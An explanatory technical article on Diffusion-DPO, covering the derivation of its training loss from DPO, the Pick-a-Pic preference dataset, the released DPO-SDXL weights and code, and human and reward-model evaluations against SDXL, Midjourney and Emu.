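# Diffusion-DPO: tuning Stable Diffusion XL on human preferences

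## Image generators and human preference data before Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO is a method for training image generators on human preferences. It starts from a finished text-to-image model and a collection of preference pairs. Each pair is two images made for the same text prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. Training then shifts the model towards the preferred images and away from the rejected ones. Bram Wallace and colleagues at Salesforce and Stanford University published the method in November 2023. In December they released DPO-SDXL, a version of Stability AI's open-weight generator Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 (SDXL) tuned with the method. Most of what they needed was already public: the model, a loss function devised for language models, and a large dataset of people's choices between generated images.

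### How SDXL learns and generates

SDXL is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. A training step takes an image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and blends the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

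The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, so $x_1$ is nearly the clean image and $x_{1000}$ is practically pure noise. The network receives the blend and the noise level, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise that went in. Its denoising error is the squared difference between the two:

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

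Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce this error over many images and noise levels. A text-to-image model also receives the caption, so it learns to estimate the noise given what the picture should show.

To generate an image, the sampler reverses the noising process. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a scaled part of the noise the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this at each lower noise level until a clean image remains. Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps, but later samplers skip most of them.

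A language model can compute the exact probability that it will write a given sentence. A diffusion model can't do this for a finished image, because many denoising paths lead to the same image, too many to add up. The denoising error is a loose substitute. Ho and colleagues derived it from a bound on the image's probability, then dropped the bound's weights because this produced better images. On a benchmark of small images, dropping them lowered FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), from 13.51 to 3.17.

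*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) applied the recipe at a larger scale. Its denoising network has 2.6 billion parameters, about three times as many as earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Two text encoders turn the prompt into vectors for the network, which works on a compressed form of the image, a 128×128 grid. A separate decoder then expands the grid into a picture of about 1024×1024 pixels. The team trained the network for 600,000 steps on small images and 200,000 on medium ones before moving to full size. Users can set a guidance scale, which exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Higher settings tend to give better pictures with less variety.

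In a user study comparing four models, people chose SDXL's output 36.93% of the time and the output of SDXL with an optional second network that refines details 48.44% of the time. They chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 less than 8% of the time each. However, SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations. Podell and colleagues took this disagreement as a reason to rely on human judges. They also reported that SDXL still produced malformed hands, let colours leak from one object to another, and rendered long passages of text poorly.

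### Early ways of adding human feedback

The denoising error doesn't measure whether people like the picture. According to Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences*, developers in 2023 usually addressed this with a second round of the same training on visually appealing images. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees good examples but no rejected ones. Developers of language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 were by then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

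Several groups had used human feedback to tune image generators before Diffusion-DPO. Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgements of whether pictures had the right colours, counts and backgrounds, then used its scores to weight the images in fine-tuning. The tuned model's pictures matched their prompts better, but Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) noted in *DPOK* that this kind of tuning often damages the pictures, leaving them over-saturated or less like photographs.

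In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a more general reward model. Hired annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users, yielding 136,892 comparisons. To tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team ran it through most of the denoising steps, scored its estimate of the final image, and backpropagated the gradient of that score through a single late step. They used a late step because, in a 40-step run, the scores reliably indicated the quality of the final image only after about step 30. Human judges preferred the tuned model to the original in 58.79% of comparisons on real users' prompts. When Xu and colleagues reran Lee's weighting method, judges preferred its results to the original model's in only 39.52% of comparisons, though a competitor's rerun is fairly weak evidence against a method.

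In May 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which brought reinforcement learning proper to image generators. DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only for the finished picture. It doesn't need the probability of the whole image, which is hard to compute, because each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution and its probability is easy to compute. The reward can be any number a program can produce. Black and colleagues tried the size of the compressed file, a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. Their prompts were narrow, mostly animals, sometimes doing household things. In the prompt-matching runs, nearly all the pictures drifted towards a cartoon style that the prompts hadn't specified. The team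 left for later work the problem of over-optimisation, in which a model moves so far from its starting point that it stops being useful.

DPOK, developed independently at about the same time, addressed that risk. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward and added a penalty that grows as the tuned model's denoising steps diverge from the original's. In their tests, DPOK generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both image quality and fidelity to the prompt.

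All of these methods need a reward model or another automatic scorer. The reinforcement learning methods must also generate new images throughout training, which is slow.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to tune language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and Stefano Ermon, who both worked on that paper, later worked on Diffusion-DPO as well.

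Their method, DPO, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ then depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

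RLHF trains a model $\pi$ to maximize its average score from a reward model, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The penalty is beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without it, the model could start producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

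This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high scores. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add to one, and which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the score instead:

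$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the tuned model $\pi_\theta$, the reference model and the human choices, and no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

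Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ measures how much more probable the winner is under the tuned model than under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the loser. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all preference pairs. When training starts from the reference model, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero, so the predicted probability of preferring the winner is one half for every pair. Training then makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, relative to the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When the team removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

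The DPO loss requires the probability of a complete output, which a diffusion model lacks. Two groups published ways around this in November 2023. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, followed DDPO and applied the DPO loss to single denoising steps. They estimated that updating over a whole run of 20 to 50 steps would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. In their method, D3PO, the model generates two images for a prompt, a person picks one, and the method applies that choice to the steps that led to each image. The team used it to reduce deformed hands and bodies and to make outputs safer. They believed theirs was the first work to tune diffusion models without a reward model, but Diffusion-DPO appeared the same month, so the order matters little.

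*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the drawback of working without a reward model, as D3PO does. A reward model can score images for new prompts and be reused across training runs, while direct methods need preference data for the tuning itself. D3PO collects that data from people during training. Diffusion-DPO, which uses the denoising error in place of the missing probability, trains on existing pairs, so it needed a large public collection of them.

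### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, had assembled such a collection a few months earlier. They built a web app where people could generate images from their own prompts, and logged users' activity with their consent. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. This repeats until the user changes the prompt. The team also tried showing four images, and showing two without a tie option, but showing two and allowing ties kept users more engaged and produced more agreement between raters.

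The users came from social media and wanted pictures for themselves, unlike the hired annotators behind ImageReward. They had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app, and limited how many interactions each user could have, initially to 1,000.

By the time of the paper, the app had collected 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts and 6,394 users. The paper's experiments used a smaller, filtered snapshot of 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. Both datasets are somewhat less varied than their sizes suggest, because there are about 15 rankings per prompt and the preferred image stays on screen, so the same picture can win several pairs in a row. The standard DPO loss also can't use ties, since it needs a winner and a loser.

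The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of SDXL, at different guidance scales. Two images in a pair could therefore differ in model, guidance scale, or only the random noise they started from. With an early SDXL variant, people usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3, so some of the labels presumably reflect little more than a preference for strong guidance. Many of the images are also worse than those the finished SDXL produces, which makes the results of tuning SDXL on them harder to interpret.

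The app blocked prompts containing phrases from a list of sexual and other unsuitable terms, and the team later filtered the data again. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledged that some unsuitable images and prompts remained. They also warned that some users may have judged images carelessly and that the preferences may reflect users' biases.

The same paper introduced PickScore, a reward model trained on the dataset. It adapts CLIP, a network that places texts and images in a shared space, to score the preferred image closer to the prompt and to score tied images equally. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. On 500 held-out examples, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for random guessing. A prediction received half credit if either it or the user's label was a tie, but not both.

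Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman, but the annotators were at a disadvantage. They were friends and colleagues of the researchers, guessing which image a stranger had chosen. The stranger had written the prompt and knew what picture it was meant to produce, while the annotators had only the prompt to go on, which might leave out much of the idea. The margin was also equivalent to only about a dozen answers out of 500. The low human score seems more informative than the margin, because it suggests that much of what decides these choices isn't visible in the prompt and the two images. Any model trained on the labels would therefore be learning from data with a good deal of noise.

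PickScore tracks people's choices far better than the older metrics. When human judges ranked the output of nine model configurations, PickScore's correlation with their rankings was 0.917, while FID's was −0.900. Compared with the CLIP model it started from, PickScore often scores the more attractive image higher, sometimes even when that image follows the prompt less closely.

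## How the training loss works

The DPO loss depends on the probability of a finished output, which a diffusion model can't compute because too many denoising paths lead to the same image. Diffusion-DPO is mostly about finding a substitute for this probability.

A path runs through $T$ noise levels, from pure noise $x_T$ down to the finished image $x_0$. The probability of a single path is a product of simple factors:

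$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, and each factor is a Gaussian. The probability of the image alone is the sum of the probabilities of every path that ends in it. *Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both restate the Diffusion-DPO loss before introducing variants of it.

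### From whole images to single noise levels

Diffusion-DPO avoids the sum by scoring the complete path instead of the finished image. An image's score is then the average score of the paths that could have led to it. The penalty for straying from the reference model also applies to paths. This makes the objective somewhat stricter, because it now penalizes a model that makes the same images as the reference model by different paths.

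The rest of the DPO argument carries over, and $Z(c)$ cancels as before. Write $\rho$ for the log-ratio of a path's probability under the two models:

$$\rho=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}$$

The loss, which *PopAlign* (2024) also states in this path form, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\big[\rho^{w}-\rho^{l}\big]\Big)\Big]$$

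The inner average runs over the paths by which the tuned model could have reached the stored winner and the stored loser.

Training on this loss directly isn't feasible because the dataset contains finished images but not the denoising paths that led to them, and there is no practical way to sample a path that the tuned model would have taken to a given image. Even with the paths, each update would have to backpropagate through every denoising step. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this takes a great deal of memory and computation and can be unstable.

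Diffusion-DPO fills in the missing paths with the noising formula from ordinary diffusion training. It adds noise to the winning and losing images in the dataset and treats the noised copies as the intermediate images of each path. The formula gives the copy at any noise level in one step, so training never has to generate an image.

This is the main approximation in the derivation. It is reasonable because a diffusion model learns to undo this kind of noising. A perfectly trained model's paths to an image would look like noised copies of that image. Real models fall short of this, and the match is probably worse for images the model would rarely generate. That may matter for Pick-a-Pic, whose images came from several generators. The match can also get worse during tuning, as the model moves away from its starting point.

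*Inversion-DPO* (2025) argues that the substitution introduces large estimation errors. It instead proposes running a deterministic sampler backwards from each stored image to recover a path from the reference model, so that every term in the loss can be computed exactly. However, this takes many network evaluations per image, while adding noise takes none.

The next step breaks the path into pieces. The log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its $T$ denoising steps, $\rho=\rho_1+\dots+\rho_T$, which is the same as $T$ times their average. That average is still inside the logarithm, where a single random draw can't stand in for it without bias. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality applies: the function of an average is never more than the average of the function. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference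 Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) goes through the same two moves, first the noised copies and then the bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}\;\lesssim\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\,\big(\rho_t^{w}-\rho_t^{l}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The sign is $\lesssim$ rather than $\le$ because the noised copies have already replaced the true paths. Training now needs only one random noise level for each pair.

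The bound is tight only when the winner's margin over the loser, the quantity inside $\sigma$, is the same at every noise level. Suppose the margin is +2 at half of the levels and −2 at the other half. The margin then averages to zero over the whole path, so the path loss is 0.693, the value for a coin flip. The bound, which is the average of the separate losses, is 1.127. Minimizing the bound therefore favours models that rank the pair correctly at every noise level, which the path loss doesn't require.

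### From step probabilities to denoising errors

The remaining quantity to compute is $\rho_t$ for a single step. Each step samples $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the noise the network predicts. The log-probability of $x_{t-1}$ falls with its squared distance from that mean. Both models use the same variance, so the other terms in the two Gaussians cancel.

Gu and colleagues then replace $x_{t-1}$ with its average value, given the clean image and the noised copy. The distance from the centre becomes the gap between the noise that went in and the noise the network predicted:

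$$\rho_t=-\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ is positive and depends only on the noise level. Using the average, which Gu and colleagues describe as an approximation, introduces very little error because, with equal variances, the log-ratio is linear in $x_{t-1}$, so its value at the average equals its average value.

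The treatment of $\lambda_t$ matters more. As *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes, people training diffusion models often treat this weight as a constant, much as Ho and colleagues did in the original recipe. Doing so changes how much each noise level counts, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the path loss. It does make the formula short. With $T$ and the constant weight absorbed into beta, the loss in Fu and colleagues' notation is

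$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(L^{w}-L^{l})\big)\big]$$

$$L=\tfrac12\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2-\tfrac12\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

where $L^w$ is the value of $L$ for the winner and $L^l$ the value for the loser. A negative $L$ means that the tuned model denoises that image better than the reference model does.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) compares this single-step substitute with the exact log-ratio in a setting where the exact value is available. The researchers reversed a known share of the labels in a set of 2,714 comparisons, then estimated that share from each measure. When no labels were reversed, the single-step estimate was 21.1%. The single-step version also gave 193 comparisons a more than 95% probability of being reversed, while the exact version gave none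 a probability above 50%. At the other reversal rates, the single-step estimate was too high by a similar amount.

That is a large error, but it is hard to say how much of it carries over to tuning an image generator. Spotting individual bad labels depends heavily on each measurement. Training averages over millions of random draws, which should remove some of the noise, though not any systematic bias.

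### What the loss rewards

Salesforce says the model should get better at denoising preferred images and relatively worse at denoising rejected ones. The change is relative because only the difference between $L^w$ and $L^l$ enters the loss.

Here is an illustrative example with beta at 5,000. The errors are averages over all the numbers in the compressed image.

| | Reference model's error | Tuned model's error | $L$ |
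|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1000 | 0.0998 | −0.00010 |
| Loser | 0.1200 | 0.1203 | +0.00015 |

The difference $L^w-L^l$ is −0.00025. Multiplying by −5,000 gives 1.25, and $\sigma(1.25)$ is about 0.78. The loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(1.25)$, or about 0.252. At the start of training both values of $L$ are zero, so the loss is 0.693.

The loser starts with a higher error than the winner in this example, but that doesn't affect the result. Some pictures are harder to denoise than others, and subtracting the reference model's error removes most of that difference.

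Now suppose the tuned model's errors were 0.1002 for the winner and 0.1207 for the loser. The model has become worse at denoising both images, but $L^w-L^l$ is still −0.00025 and the loss is still 0.252. Nothing in the formula prevents this, and Fu and colleagues found that the winner's error tends to rise in practice.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recasts the loss as binary classification, in which the image generator also serves as a classifier that predicts which of two images a person preferred. The 0.78 in the example is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The update for each pair is scaled by the probability given to the wrong answer, which has dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.22. If the model had ranked the pair wrongly by the same margin, this factor would be 0.78. The factor scales the winner's and loser's gradients equally, so it changes the size of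 the update but not its direction.

### What beta does

In the first version of the example, changes of only 0.2% and 0.25% in the tuned model's errors reduced the loss by almost two thirds. A large beta keeps the model close to the reference model because tiny changes are enough to make the loss small, and the updates then shrink. If beta were 250, the same errors would give a loss of 0.662, and the gap between winner and loser would have to be 20 times as large to bring the loss down to 0.252.

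A model that moves too far from its starting point can produce worse images. *DeRaDiff* (2026) labels the images from a version of SDXL tuned with beta at 250 as severely reward-hacked, meaning that the model had exploited the training signal at the expense of the pictures. The paper uses a version tuned with beta at 2,000 as its reference for better behaviour.

The released code's command for Stable Diffusion 1.5 sets beta to 5,000. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 5,000 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and calls this the original setting. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also uses 5,000 on both models for a version of the method that trains on freshly generated images.

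These beta values don't transfer easily between formulas. Beta includes the number of noise levels and the step weight as factors, so it isn't comparable with the beta of a language model. It also depends on whether the errors are averaged or summed. SDXL's compressed image has more than 16,000 grid positions, so summing the errors instead of averaging them would require a beta smaller by at least that factor. Pham and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so a beta of 5,000 in their formula is equivalent to 10,000 in Fu and colleagues'.

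### The training recipe

One training step, as Fu and colleagues set it out, goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt with its winner and loser, and draw a random noise level and one noise pattern.
2. Add the same noise to both images.
3. Run the tuned model and the reference model on both noised images, which makes four network evaluations.
4. Compute the loss from the four errors, and update the tuned model.

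The formulas in Gu and colleagues and in Pham and colleagues give each image its own noise. verl-omni's *diffusion dpo*, the documentation for a 2026 training library, describes using the same noise for both images, as Fu and colleagues do. This presumably makes the comparison steadier, since neither image can get an easier noise sample.

The reference model makes two of the four noise predictions but takes less than half of the computation, because it is frozen and needs no gradients. On a single A100 GPU, Fu and colleagues measured 183 seconds for a full update of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, and 162 seconds with MaPO, a related method that has no reference model.

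Fu and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs in each batch, using the official settings for each method. That is about 4.1 million pairs, so a run goes through the Pick-a-Pic comparisons several times, with new noise each time. At 183 seconds a step, a run would take a little over four days on one A100.

According to the code's README, as reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, 2,000 training steps take about 24 hours on 16 GPUs. The sample command puts one pair on each GPU and updates the model after every round, which would make a batch of 16 pairs. Reaching a batch of 2,048 pairs requires accumulating gradients over 128 rounds before each update. The learning rate rises over the first 500 steps and then stays constant. Images are 512 pixels wide for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,024 for SDXL. SDXL also uses the Adafactor optimizer, which needs less memory than the AdamW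 optimizer used for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The learning rate is the easiest part of the recipe to get wrong. Fu and colleagues give $10^{-8}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $10^{-9}$ for SDXL. But the sample command for Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns on an option that multiplies the rate by the batch size, which the README describes as very helpful. With a batch of 2,048, a rate of $10^{-8}$ becomes about $2\times10^{-5}$. Gu and colleagues built on the same code, but the formula they report gives a rate of about $8\times10^{-9}$, roughly 2,500 times lower. The most likely explanation is that they left out the scaling.

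Other groups therefore don't always use the same training settings when they rerun Diffusion-DPO. For example, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* uses a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ times the batch size for SDXL as well, and stops after 600 steps on that model and 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These settings could partly explain a weak result for Diffusion-DPO in a later comparison.

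### The released weights and code

Meihua Dang, one of the method's developers, trained and released tuned versions of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The file history of Hugging Face's *dpo-sdxl-text2image-v1* (2023) shows that the SDXL weights were uploaded on 17 December 2023. Their OpenRAIL++ licence permits broad reuse but prohibits a list of harmful uses. The training code was released ten days later, with a README that links to both sets of weights.

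The Hugging Face model card, *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, lists the second version of Pick-a-Pic as the training data. Its sample program loads the ordinary SDXL and swaps in a new denoising network, leaving the text encoders and decoder as Stability AI released them. SDXL users could therefore try the tuned model by changing a few lines of code, and compare the two versions on the same prompt and starting noise.

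Salesforce published the training code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Wallace and colleagues adapted the script from Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for diffusion models, which later added a version of the method. One setting switches from Diffusion-DPO to supervised fine-tuning, so the two can be compared using the same code. Another replaces the human labels with the choices of an automatic scorer such as PickScore or HPS. According to the README, the release is for research only, and users should check accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying the model.

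## What the human and automatic evaluations found

Salesforce's main test compared DPO-SDXL with the model it started from. The team generated images from both for 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts and 800 in the HPS benchmark, two public test sets. Five people judged each pair on which image they liked better overall, which was more visually appealing, and which matched the prompt better. The majority vote decided each comparison. According to Salesforce, DPO-SDXL won about two thirds of the time.

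With this many prompts, the sampling error is only one or two percentage points, so the result isn't due to chance in which prompts were selected. But majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each vote went to DPO-SDXL 59% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would choose it in about 67% of comparisons. So one person judging a single pair would probably pick DPO-SDXL somewhat less than two thirds of the time.

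Gu and colleagues note that the raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and criticise this kind of evaluation as expensive and hard to reproduce. But it has an advantage here, because the raters were presumably not the people who had labelled Pick-a-Pic, so the test shows that tuning on one group's choices produced images that another group also liked.

Salesforce also reports a substantial improvement in pictures of people, a common source of complaints about AI-generated images. It had not trained the model specifically for this, and its evidence is a set of example images.

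### Midjourney, Emu and SDXL Turbo

Salesforce then tested both models against two closed image generators, Midjourney 5.1 and Meta's Emu. For Midjourney, the team took 346 images from a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle and ran the same prompts through SDXL and DPO-SDXL. Five crowdworkers chose the image they preferred in each pair, and the majority again decided. For Emu, the team used only 200 prompts, drawn at random from PartiPrompts, because collecting Emu's images through a web browser was slow.

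| Opponent | Prompts | SDXL won | DPO-SDXL won | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 5.1 | 346 | 42% | 51% | 2.7 points |
| Emu | 200 | 39% | 46% | 3.5 points |

The standard errors are $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $p$ is the win rate. Two standard errors either side of DPO-SDXL's result against Midjourney give a range of roughly 46% to 56%. Salesforce concluded that tuning had enabled an open model to match Midjourney, but at this sample size "match" can only mean that any remaining difference was too small for the test to detect. The range is consistent with a modest win or loss, but not with a deficit as large as SDXL's. Narrowing it to one point either side would have taken about 10,000 prompts.

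The Emu result is weaker. The same calculation gives a range of 39% to 53%, which includes both a tie and the untuned model's score. If the two tests against Emu are treated as independent samples, the seven-point gain has a standard error of about five points. The nine-point gain against Midjourney is better supported, with a standard error of about four. The true errors may be a little smaller, because both versions of SDXL were compared with the same images from each rival model.

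Salesforce warned that these were not "apples-to-apples comparisons", because it didn't have either competitor's training data or Midjourney's training recipe. The tests compare finished products, so they can't show how Diffusion-DPO compares with the methods Midjourney and Meta used to tune their own models. Comparing SDXL with DPO-SDXL within each test is more informative about the method, since the tuning is the only known difference between them.

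A smaller experiment applied the same loss to SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the model that makes an image in one to four steps. An early tuned version, which Salesforce described as still in development, won 55% of comparisons on PartiPrompts with four-step images. If the team used all 1,632 prompts, the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the automatic scores disagree

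Later papers mostly evaluate DPO-SDXL with reward models, which are cheaper than human raters and give the same score every time. They usually use PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, which comes with its own test prompts. Three groups scored the same published weights, but their results differ more than one might expect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, found that DPO-SDXL scored clearly higher than SDXL on all three reward models. Fu and colleagues found negligible improvement on PickScore. Each cell below gives SDXL's average score first and DPO-SDXL's second.

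| Test prompts | Source | PickScore | HPS v2 score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | Gu and colleagues | 0.2269 → 0.2316 | 0.2790 → 0.2808 | 0.808 → 1.049 |
| HPS v2 | Li and colleagues | 0.2271 → 0.2314 | 0.2730 → 0.2777 | 0.675 → 0.961 |
| HPS v2 | Fu and colleagues | 0.2290 → 0.2288 | 0.2900 → 0.2927 | 0.905 → 1.016 |
| PartiPrompts | Gu and colleagues | 0.2256 → 0.2289 | 0.2772 → 0.2764 | 0.668 → 1.032 |
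| PartiPrompts | Li and colleagues | 0.2249 → 0.2286 | 0.2714 → 0.2763 | 0.601 → 0.952 |
| PartiPrompts | Fu and colleagues | 0.2277 → 0.2279 | 0.2880 → 0.2900 | 0.857 → 1.064 |

Differences in the third decimal place are hard to interpret, and Gu and colleagues complain that these scores vary too little to reflect how different the images look to people. Win rates are easier to interpret. On the HPS v2 prompts, DPO-SDXL's image got a higher PickScore than SDXL's 70.5% of the time in Li and colleagues' test and 48.25% of the time in Fu and colleagues', a 22-point gap that sampling error can't explain.

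The number of denoising steps and the guidance scale don't explain it either, because both groups used 50 steps and a scale of 7.5. The win rates are multiples of 0.25 points in Li and colleagues' paper and 0.125 points in Fu and colleagues', which implies that they used 400 and 800 prompts. But the choice of prompts is an unlikely cause, because the two groups got similar results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They reported PickScores of 0.2089 and 0.2088 for the untuned model on the HPS v2 prompts, and found that the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO beat it on 77.5% and 76.4% of prompts.

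The disagreement therefore seems to come from how each group ran SDXL in particular. Image size, sampler and numerical precision are all possible causes. Fu and colleagues' figures look like the outlier, since Gu and colleagues' PickScores are close to Li and colleagues' for both versions of SDXL and both sets of prompts. But Fu and colleagues got better scores from the untuned SDXL than anyone else did, so part of DPO-SDXL's advantage may disappear under settings that suit the original model.

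None of the three groups was neutral. Each was proposing a competitor to Diffusion-DPO or a modification of it, so each had some reason to accept a weak baseline. Li's co-authors included Meihua Dang and Stefano Ermon, who had also worked on Diffusion-DPO.

ImageReward gives the most consistent support for the tuning, with scores rising in all six comparisons by 0.11 to 0.36. PickScore was trained on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic users, the same source as DPO-SDXL's training labels, so a higher PickScore partly shows that the tuning fit its training data. ImageReward is a more independent check because it was trained on other people's judgments of other images.

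On the HPS v2 prompts, all three groups found only a tiny increase in the LAION aesthetic score, which rates an image's looks without reference to the prompt. In Fu and colleagues' tests, for example, the average rose from 6.127 to 6.138. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, rose in five of the six comparisons. SDXL's images were already attractive by this kind of measure, so there may have been more room to improve how well they followed the prompt. But an aesthetic predictor is crude and may miss the kinds of detail that people noticed.

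### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone is a simpler alternative to Diffusion-DPO. Whether this works as well depends on the starting model, as Fu and colleagues' scores on the HPS v2 prompts show:

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5: PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
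| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO on all five of Fu and colleagues' metrics for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it made SDXL score worse on all five than before training.

Gu and colleagues found the same reversal and attributed it partly to the quality of the images in Pick-a-Pic. The second version of the dataset, on which the groups trained, contains images from Dreamlike and an early version of SDXL. These images are much better than what the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so learning to imitate them improves that model a lot. But they are worse than what the finished SDXL produces, so imitating them lowers its quality, even when it trains only on the winning images.

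Diffusion-DPO is less exposed to this problem because its loss depends on the difference between the two images. Even from a pair of mediocre pictures, the model can learn that people prefer the one with the right number of objects or the more natural face, without copying the winner's overall quality. The same property is a handicap on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because much of what that model could gain from Pick-a-Pic comes from the quality that winners and losers share.

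The first half of this pattern is well supported. In *SePPO*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts and got an ImageReward of 0.519 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.112 with Diffusion-DPO. Their scores on the other two prompt sets match Gu and colleagues' almost exactly and were probably taken from there, so they don't count as a further replication.

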